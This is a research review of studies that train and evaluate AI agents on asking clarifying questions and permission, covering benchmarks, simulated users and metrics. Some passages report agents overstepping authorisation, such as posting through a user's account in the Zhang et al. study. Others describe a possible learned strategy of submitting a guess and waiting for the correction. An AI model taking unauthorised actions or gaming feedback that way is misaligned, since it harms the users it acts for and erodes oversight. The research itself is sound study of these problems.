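Elfeki and colleagues make the strongest claim that training produces real recognition. They write that their model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it" and doesn't rely on domain-specific rules. Their main evidence is that the gains carried over between domains. Training Qwen3-32B on only database tasks or only software tasks also raised its Ask-F1 on the other kind, though by less than on the kind it was trained on.

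The database copy can't have improved at software tasks by memorising column names or typical business terms. The gaps also appear in different places, such as column descriptions in database tasks and code in software tasks. Because placeholders are banned, these tasks are less likely than automatically edited ones to contain obvious signs of editing.

However, the tasks in both domains come from the same construction process and use the same ask tool, and the training appendix mentions no fully specified tasks. An agent that had only become more willing to ask would therefore improve in both domains.

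Suppose an agent asks two questions about a task with four gaps, and one of them identifies a gap. Its precision is 50%, its recall is 25% and its Ask-F1 is 33%. If it instead asks four questions and two of them identify gaps, its precision is still 50%, but its recall and Ask-F1 both rise to 50%. Its Ask-F1 is higher only because it asked twice as many questions, since it is no better at telling what is missing.

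Precision also rose in the training domain, which is harder to explain this way. But the simulated user rejects broad questions and answers about one gap at a time, so some of the gain could come from learning to phrase questions to suit it, and the same phrasing works in both domains.

Each irrelevant question lowers the reward by 0.1, which gives the agent some reason to be selective. This teaches it which details of an incomplete task to ask about, but gives it no practice at recognising when nothing is missing. A simple test would be to give the trained models the complete versions of the tasks and the ask tool, then count their questions. HiL-Bench already includes these versions to measure success with full information.

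The model trained on AskBench, which began to question complete instructions after its training, shows why this test is needed.

### Trained agents on clear and unclear requests

Two studies trained agents to ask questions, then tested them on both clear and unclear requests. In one, *CLEAT*, Huang and colleagues trained an agent together with a controller that estimates the value of each question. This raised the share of correct decisions about whether to ask from 65.7% to 84.0% on IN3, the best result of the 14 methods they compared.

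*Tell Me More!* (2024), which introduced IN3, lists 108 test instructions, of which 95 are vague and 13 clear. A typical vague one is to find the best yoga class in "my city", without specifying the city or what makes a class good. An agent that asked about all 108 would be right 95 times, or 88.0%, which is higher than any of the 14 methods scored. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can tell vague instructions from clear ones.

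*CLEAT* asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Together with its overall score, this implies that over three runs it was right on 244 of 285 vague instructions and 28 of 39 clear ones, so it asked for clarification on only 28% of the clear ones. It therefore distinguished vague instructions from clear ones, although the estimate for clear instructions rests on only 13 different examples.

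Part of the improvement came from asking more often. The untrained model's score implies that it asked questions on roughly 61% to 75% of the vague instructions, depending on how it did on the clear ones. The result also reflects both the agent and its controller, since the controller decides when to add a question.

IN3 counts any question about a vague instruction as correct, but there are sometimes good alternatives to asking. One instruction was to write a program that reads a table and calculates "the average". The untrained model always averaged the first column. In one attempt, the trained model instead wrote a program that let the user choose the column, which made it largely unnecessary to ask which one to average. A test like IN3 would mark an agent wrong for doing this without asking if the instruction were labelled "vague".

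Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to interrupt its reasoning with questions. They took examples of another model's reasoning and found the steps where that model was least certain of its next words. GPT-4o-mini inserted questions and answers at those steps, and the 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the result. A model can also be uncertain because a problem is hard, even when the problem is complete, so this kind of uncertainty doesn't always mean that information is missing.

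The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a simulated user. A correct answer earned a base score, which can be set to 1 here. If the model had asked *n* questions along the way, a correct answer earned

$$1 + H \cdot \frac{N - n}{N - 1}$$

*N* is the maximum number of turns, 5 in these experiments, and *H* is another model's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. With a rating of 0.8, a correct answer earns 1.8 after one question and 1.4 after three, but only 1 if the model didn't ask. The formula discourages repeated questions, but asking one question never earns less than asking none. The requests in this stage were also ambiguous from the start, so the training gave the model no clear reason not to ask.

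Afterwards the researchers tested the model on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, with each question labelled ambiguous or clear. The model scored 60.0% on deciding whether to ask, compared with 55.5% for GPT-4o and 53.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, neither of which they had trained to ask. The scores give ambiguous and clear questions equal weight, so always asking would score 50%.

The trained model's lead could mean that it was better at recognising ambiguity or only that it was readier to ask. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two with a measure called *d′*:

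$$d' = z(\text{share of unclear requests asked about}) - z(\text{share of clear requests asked about})$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If an agent asks equally often about both kinds, *d′* is 0, whether it asks rarely or constantly.

| Model | Trained to ask? | Test | Asks when unclear | Asks when clear | *d′* |
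|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLEAT* | Yes | IN3 | 85.6% | 28% | 1.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Abg-CoQA | 49.5% | 29.5% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | No | Abg-CoQA | 15.4% | 4.4% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Abg-CoQA | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.3 |

By this measure, GPT-4o told ambiguous and clear questions apart slightly better than the trained model did. The trained model scored higher overall mainly because it asked much more readily. Chen and colleagues conclude that their reward taught the model to identify necessary clarifications, but these numbers support a weaker conclusion. They don't report how their model did on this test before training. GPT-4o is probably a much larger model, so theirs may have started lower and improved considerably.

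The value for *CLEAT* isn't comparable with the others because some instructions in IN3 are much more obviously vague than an ambiguous question about a text. Still, it's the best evidence that a trained agent can ask about incomplete requests without also asking about complete ones.

### The same task with and without its gap

Clear and unclear requests in IN3 and Abg-CoQA are about different things, so a model might be reacting to the subject or style of a request rather than to missing information. Ambig-DS avoids this by pairing a complete and an ambiguous version of the same data-science task. Stoisser and colleagues recorded how often each of five agents asked about each version. They hadn't trained any of the agents to ask.

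The agents' behaviour also depended on their instructions. They asked too often about complete tasks when the prompt was permissive, and silently picked an interpretation of ambiguous tasks when it was conservative. No combination of model and prompt produced an agent that asked reliably when information was missing and didn't ask when the task was complete. The prompts seem to have changed how willing the agents were to ask without making them much better at telling when they should.

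When the agents couldn't ask, they could still have mentioned the ambiguity in their answer. Depending on the model, they chose the wrong target column in 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks, and they didn't mention the ambiguity in any of those cases.

Nobody has reported the same measurement for the copies of Qwen3-32B trained on HiL-Bench. An agent that had learned to recognise missing information should ask more questions than before about the ambiguous version of each pair, but no more than before about the complete version. If it had only become more willing to ask, it would ask more about both.

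### Facts that sound equally important

An agent that recognises missing information still has to decide whether it matters. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks in areas such as delivery routes and staff rosters. The agent gets a request and some records, while a simulated operator knows facts that the records lack. Some of those facts change the best plan. Others are decoys, called twins, which have the same form and sound just as important but don't change it.

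One task is to plan rides for passengers with two vehicles while driving as little as possible. According to the records, vehicle 1 can return as late as 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. In the twin task, vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. An agent can't tell from the wording which deadline matters, so it has to work out how each would affect its plan.

A program calculates the value of each fact as a regret:

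$$\text{regret} = \min_{x}\;\max\bigl\{\,L_0(x),\;L_1(x)\,\bigr\}$$

Here *x* is a plan, *L*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) is its loss if the fact doesn't hold, and *L*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) is its loss if it does. A loss of 0 means the plan is the best possible, and a loss of 1 means nobody could carry it out. The regret is the worst loss the agent risks if it picks the safest plan without asking. If one plan is best either way, the regret is zero, as it is for every twin.

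The deadline of vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353, because the best plan that meets it is 35% longer than the best plan without it. Once the agent knows all the other hidden facts, the regret drops to 0.007. For a limit of 25 minutes per ride, the regret instead rises from zero by itself to 0.141 when the other facts hold. An agent therefore can't rank its questions once and then work through the list.

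A missing fact can even change the profit without being worth asking about. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price.

Tang and colleagues tested four general-purpose models that they hadn't trained to ask. For the three that asked regularly, the operator revealed 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins before the agent submitted its first plan. Since the operator sometimes volunteered a fact, the researchers also counted only the facts that the agents had asked about:

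| Model | Facts that matter | Twins | Facts that matter, 17 large tasks | Twins, 17 large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39% | 27% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36% | 31% | 28% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36% | 29% | 15% | 17% |

GLM-5.3 Flash, the fourth model, asked almost no questions. The other three slightly favoured questions about the facts that mattered, but this preference disappeared on the large tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 11.2 questions per large task, so the problem wasn't a lack of questions.

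The plans failed mostly because facts were missing. When the agents had to ask for those facts, between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with between 5% and 28% when they had every fact from the start.

Asking about a twin isn't always a mistake, though. One question can cover up to three objects, so an agent may sensibly ask when both vehicles have to be back. The operator then reveals both the fact that matters and its twin. The benchmark limits the number of messages but doesn't otherwise penalise questions. This may explain why the agents learned so many twins, but not why they missed about half or more of the facts that mattered.

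These twins would make better training decoys than irrelevant details someone made up, because a solver can prove that the twins don't change the best plan. An agent that learned to prefer the facts that matter couldn't be relying on their wording. The method only works for tasks with a precise mathematical model, which excludes most software engineering and writing.

### Recognition without asking

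Agents may recognise missing information more often than they ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5, on 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset. They had not trained any of these models to ask. Of the questions, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Each model first answered the questions and separately judged whether they were ambiguous.

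When judging whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. But when they had to answer the questions, even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that training had rewarded direct answers and so taught the models not to mention ambiguity they had detected.

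The figures for ambiguous questions overstate the models' judgment, because a model that tends to label questions ambiguous will get most of these right whether or not it recognises what makes them ambiguous. Most models did noticeably worse on clear questions, many of which they also labelled ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

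The models in the study also seemed to rely on a surface cue. In some tests, they received Wikipedia passages along with the question. The passages made them more likely to judge clear questions correctly but didn't improve their judgment of ambiguous ones, and some models got worse at judging those. The models also asked even fewer clarifying questions. Su and Cardie think the models took the passages as a sign that the question was answerable, instead of checking whether they supported several answers. An agent with a folder full of documents could make the same mistake, so builders should include tasks in which plenty of relevant material still doesn't settle the decisive fact.

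If models already recognise some gaps but rarely act on them, training may mainly teach them to ask about those gaps. That would explain how only 120 tasks in one domain could improve a model's questions in another. This would be useful, but the trained model would still miss the gaps it failed to notice before.

### Testing on unfamiliar gaps

A stricter test of recognition would use types of gap that the agent never met in training. An agent that had learned to react to vague phrases should do badly when two precise statements contradict each other. Elfeki and colleagues changed the domain between training and testing but used the same three types of gap in both.

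The *CLEAT* experiments come somewhat closer to answering this question. Huang and colleagues trained an agent on travel planning and a puzzle game, then tested it without further training on an environment in which users make vague requests. Its cumulative score rose from 185.5 to 209.2, compared with 196.4 after GRPO. Some of what the agent learned therefore carried over to a differently built environment. However, the score gives credit for the details that the agent recovers, so it measures what the agent asks more than whether it recognises that a request is complete.

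HiL-Bench would suit a stricter version of this test because each of its gaps is labelled by type. Builders could restore the missing text for all 247 contradictions, train an agent on the remaining gaps, and test it on tasks whose only gaps are contradictions. The test set would also need fully specified tasks, or an agent that had only learned to ask more often would pass.

Researchers could also record the model's internal activity just before it decides whether to ask, then train a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the task has a gap. The classifier might pick up a surface cue such as the word "quick", so it would have to work on all four versions of the pit-stop task, including the one in which the notes define the word. None of the three studies of trained agents reports such a test. Even a successful classifier would show only that the model represents the gap.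 The model might not use that information when deciding whether to ask, just as the older models recognised ambiguity without asking about it.

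## Does the learned asking carry over to real users and to other reasons for asking?

Asking learned from simulated users carried over to real people in a preregistered study with 76 participants, who got better results while answering fewer questions. But every participant had a fixed goal in view. Outside the study, people may leave facts out of their answers or not know what they need. It is also unclear whether an agent that has learned to ask for information will ask for permission, since no published training study appears to have measured this.

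### The trained assistant with real people

M R and colleagues recruited people online to use both the untrained Qwen3-8B and the version they had trained as a picture assistant with patient simulated users. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph and wrote a request in their own words for a matching picture. The assistant asked questions one at a time until the participant chose to stop or it had asked 15. It then wrote a description from the conversation, and an image generator turned the description into a picture.

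Each person completed six rounds with different photographs, three with each version, in random order. The analysis covers 456 rounds by 76 of the 79 people who took part. The researchers relaxed their registered exclusion threshold from 30 minutes to 25, which affected three participants.

They measured success by cosine similarity. A model converts each text or picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists is closer to 1 when the texts or pictures are more alike. The gain is the final result's similarity to the original minus the similarity that the person's first request alone would have achieved.

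| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, written description compared with the full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain, generated picture compared with the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Gain, generated picture compared with the full description | 0.0111 | 0.0251 |
| Questions the person answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
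| Time | 533.7 seconds | 439.9 seconds |

The gains in the table were about twice as large with the trained assistant. In a fourth comparison, between the written description and the photograph, similarity fell with both versions, but less with the trained one. All four differences were statistically significant, with or without an adjustment for the number of answers. When people answered no questions or only one, the two versions didn't differ significantly, which suggests that the benefit came from the conversation.

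The training helped less with people than with simulated users. Its advantage on these similarity measures was 0.014 to 0.034 with people and 0.040 to 0.195 in simulation. One likely reason is that the participants' own requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words, so there was less to ask about. M R and colleagues acknowledge that higher similarity doesn't show that people were more satisfied with the picture.

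It isn't clear why people stopped sooner with the trained assistant. M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough. But the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so people may have stopped because each exchange took more effort. Rounds with the trained assistant were 94 seconds shorter on average, which fits the first explanation better, but part of that difference may be waiting time, because the untrained model generated about twice as much text, most of it hidden reasoning.

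The assistant asked a question at every turn until the person stopped it, so the study tested the content of its questions but not its ability to decide when to ask.

The photograph also made the task unusually clear. Participants could look at it whenever they liked, so most questions about the picture had a definite answer, as they did for the simulated user, which had a full description. Someone who orders a picture for a newsletter may not have thought about the background, may be happy with several backgrounds, may change their mind after seeing a draft, or may want the assistant to decide. M R and colleagues say they didn't test such uncertain and changing wishes.

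### How people's replies differ from simulated ones

In a different study, people were less forthcoming than a simulated user after the agent made a mistake. For Ask2Decide, the set of planning tasks with facts that matter and similar-sounding decoys, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator who knows the hidden facts. The participants completed 79 sessions on 22 tasks with the same planning agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and wrote 321 replies. They had notes with these facts and could see whether each plan would work. They were told to answer only questions about a specific object, such as one vehicle.

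Tang and colleagues compared these replies with those of a default simulated operator, a language model given the same notes and answering rules. They then built a second simulated operator, CalOp, to match the people more closely. In the last row, a lower loss means a better plan.

| Measure | People | Default simulation | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply, without spaces and punctuation | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
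| Hidden facts per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that are the best possible | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

After a wrong plan, people often wrote only that it was wrong or gave a hint, while the default simulation nearly always explained what to fix. But the simulation wasn't easier to work with at every stage. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 48.5% of runs with the default simulation and 32.9% of sessions with people. After revisions, these figures fell to 6.1% and 7.6%.

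The participants were playing a role, and the instruction to answer only specific questions may have made them more reticent than a real dispatcher who wants the vans to leave on time, so the 43% may not apply elsewhere. But the default simulation had the same rule and still behaved very differently from the participants.

### Making a simulated user more like a person

CalOp writes each reply in three steps. First, a program draws the kind of reply at random, using rates from the human sessions. This sets, for example, how long the reply should be, how many facts it may contain, and whether it should reject a plan outright, give a hint or state the correction. A language model then selects the notes that the agent's message literally asks about. Finally, the model writes the reply in a second call, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

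To test CalOp, Tang and colleagues gave it the conversation that preceded each of the 321 human replies and compared its reply with the person's on 11 measures. Its average distance from the human figures was 0.213, versus 0.395 for the default simulation. In a separate test, 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented. The 0.213 figure makes CalOp look somewhat closer to people than it is, because the test included replies from the people whose behaviour set the rates, and because the researchers had tried several earlier versions.

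Simulated users that reply more like people also don't guarantee agent results closer to those with real people. The default simulation came closer than CalOp to matching the share of best possible plans that the agent reached with people. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes the same problem on customer-service tasks, where giving simulated users personas can make their behaviour more lifelike but move the agent's success rate further from its rate with real people.

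Tang and colleagues used CalOp only for testing, but their results suggest a risk in training. In the default simulation, the simulated user responds to a wrong plan with the correcting fact 93% of the time. If an agent can revise its work and its reward depends only on the final version, it may learn to submit a guess and wait for the correction. With the people in this study, an agent doing that would not have received the fact 43% of the time. The risk doesn't arise in HiL-Bench, which scores a single submission, but it would in training that lets the user react to drafts.

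CalOp also makes a new random choice at every turn. A builder who trained with it would have to fix these choices for each group of rollouts, as M R and colleagues fixed the patience setting.

The calibration could also become outdated as the agent learns. Tang and colleagues recorded how people answer one agent. In M R and colleagues' study, people wrote longer answers to the trained assistant than to the untrained one, so replies depend on how the agent asks. Builders would probably need to collect new conversations with people after the agent's questions change.

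### Requests that clients wrote themselves

In most tasks from the earlier sections, the task builder chose what to leave out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, instead started from requests that clients had themselves left incomplete. They based 100 tasks on real software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000 in total. GPT-6 Astra read each initial request and the recorded conversation between client and freelancer, and identified the requirements that mattered for delivery. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks.

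The coding agent first inspects the files and questions a simulated client, with instructions to clarify the important details. It then builds the software without further contact and passes only if the software meets every acceptance test. Nine leading models passed between 39% and 67% of the tasks, with GPT-6 Astra at the top. Li and colleagues also tested two of the models under other conditions:

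| Model | No contact with the client | Questions before building | Questions allowed while building | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking made a large difference, but the agents stopped with much still unknown. Li and colleagues excluded unusually short and long conversations and found that, by the end of the remaining ones, the nine models had fully uncovered on average only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements.

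The agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they built the software. They also answered questions about the requirements less accurately, so they seem to have understood the job less well. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up new answers with assumptions they had already built into the code. This further supports asking before building, at least when the agent can inspect the files first.

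Natural omissions test whether an agent can handle what clients actually leave out. Unlike a HiL-Bench task, a client's request may omit many details that vary in importance, and the agent can work out some of them from the files. The request also lacks the traces left by automatic editing, so an agent that had learned to react to those traces should do worse on it. Nobody has reported SWE-Clar results for the small models trained on underspecified tasks, so this drop in performance remains a prediction.

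The benchmark still differs from a real job. The researchers replaced client accounts and outside services with local substitutes, and GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client. A second copy of that model checks every reply before the agent sees it. The check was needed because about 300 of the 4,418 first drafts were wrong, and the checker may have missed others. The simulated client also knows the final requirements from the start, even if the real client worked some of them out during the project.

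Real users may not know all their requirements when they write the request. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an online shop's payments keep timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries them. The payment records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so the module would charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking them would not reveal the problem, and the agent has to read the records to find it.

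HiL-Bench excludes cases where the agent could find the missing information itself, so an agent trained only on its tasks would never earn a reward for doing so. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes the same difficulty in developing models that can recognise which gaps they can resolve by research and which only the user can settle.

### Asking for permission when no fact is missing

An agent may know how to finish a task and still lack approval. Suppose the pit-stop request is complete and specifies 25 seconds, but the database contains duplicate rows. The agent can identify them, and deleting them would correct the count. But other people use the database, and the user asked only for a count.

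*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) therefore scores requests for permission separately from requests for missing facts. The rewards in the earlier sections give an agent no reason to ask for permission. The table compares two ways of handling the duplicate rows. In the first column of rewards, a correct count adds 1 and a question subtracts 0.1. The last column also subtracts 0.5 for an unapproved deletion.

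| What the agent does | Reward for the result | HiL-Bench's reward for questions | Result, with a penalty for unapproved deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the rows without asking | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Asks, gets a yes and deletes them | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

If the user says yes, the agent's plan and expected count stay the same, so the question adds nothing to the reward and still incurs a 0.1 penalty. A refusal affects the reward only if the grader checks what happened to the database. HiL-Bench's reward also counts the question as a miss, because it doesn't address a recorded gap. The necessity check would remove such a task from the training set, since agents pass it without asking.

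*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a reward for the result would miss this problem. The study used 286 tasks built from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In one, a user asks for help with a programming error and allows the agent to consult a forum, but the agent posts a reply through the user's account. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four models. A reward for completion alone would have given full marks to all 6,327 runs in which the agent completed the task, including 1,209 with an unauthorised action.

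### Could a habit of checking spread?

Training sometimes changes behaviour that it didn't reward. The assistants in M R and colleagues' study began to ask questions when they had a choice, although training had never let them decide whether to ask. Similarly, an agent that has often benefited from consulting the user might also consult them before a risky action.

Some correlational evidence supports this idea. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the cases where they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of those where they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the amount of reasoning and the subject area. They counted questions of any kind, so the pattern isn't limited to explicit requests for permission.

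But the tasks that prompted questions may also have been the ones with the most obvious limits. The simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed, so asking was especially effective. And the researchers didn't train any agent to ask more, which would have tested whether asking caused the difference.

Other evidence suggests that the habit of asking may not carry over easily to new situations. Pochampally gave ten models the same 48 situations twice, first to judge a proposed action, then to do the task themselves with tools. Every model asked less often when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of its tool runs with a question to the user. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is uncertain. Still, if asking depends this much on the situation within a single model, a model trained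 to ask about missing thresholds may not ask before deleting something.

An agent could also mistake an answer for approval. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service system designed to prevent this. If a customer explains why they want to cancel an order, the system records the reason but doesn't treat it as consent. It then displays the exact cancellation and waits for the customer to confirm. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes a similar distinction. If a manager writes "give Sarah a bonus", the agent has to find out which Sarah and how much. If the payment is a binding commitment, the agent also needs explicit approval before it pays.

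In HiL-Bench and the picture tasks, an agent never needs this second step. It earns the reward by getting the missing fact and acting on it, so it could even learn from training to treat any answer as a signal to proceed.

Builders could train agents to ask for permission directly by adding tasks in which only approval is missing. Zhang and colleagues' tasks already list what counts as success and which actions the user didn't authorise, so a reward could require success and rule out unauthorised actions. Pochampally's matched pairs would help to teach the difference between harmless and risky actions. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent either moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or deletes it permanently.

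Such tasks would be harder to label than tasks with a missing threshold, because people disagree about when an agent should ask. Three computer-science students labelled Pochampally's situations, and 80.6% of their votes were for going ahead when the user had requested the action, compared with 52.8% when the user had requested something narrower. The models' drop was much larger, at 78 to 100 percentage points. A builder would have to decide whether to reward the students' boundary or the models'.

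Pochampally also found that three of the models had a balanced accuracy of at least 97% when following written rules about when to ask. If an organisation can state its rules in advance, giving them to the model may be more dependable than hoping that a learned habit of asking will carry over.

A fairly simple test for such a spread would be to take an agent trained only on tasks with missing information and run it, along with its untrained version, on Pochampally's pairs with real tools. If a useful habit had spread, the trained agent would ask more often than the untrained one before permanent deletions, but no more often before moving a file to the Trash.
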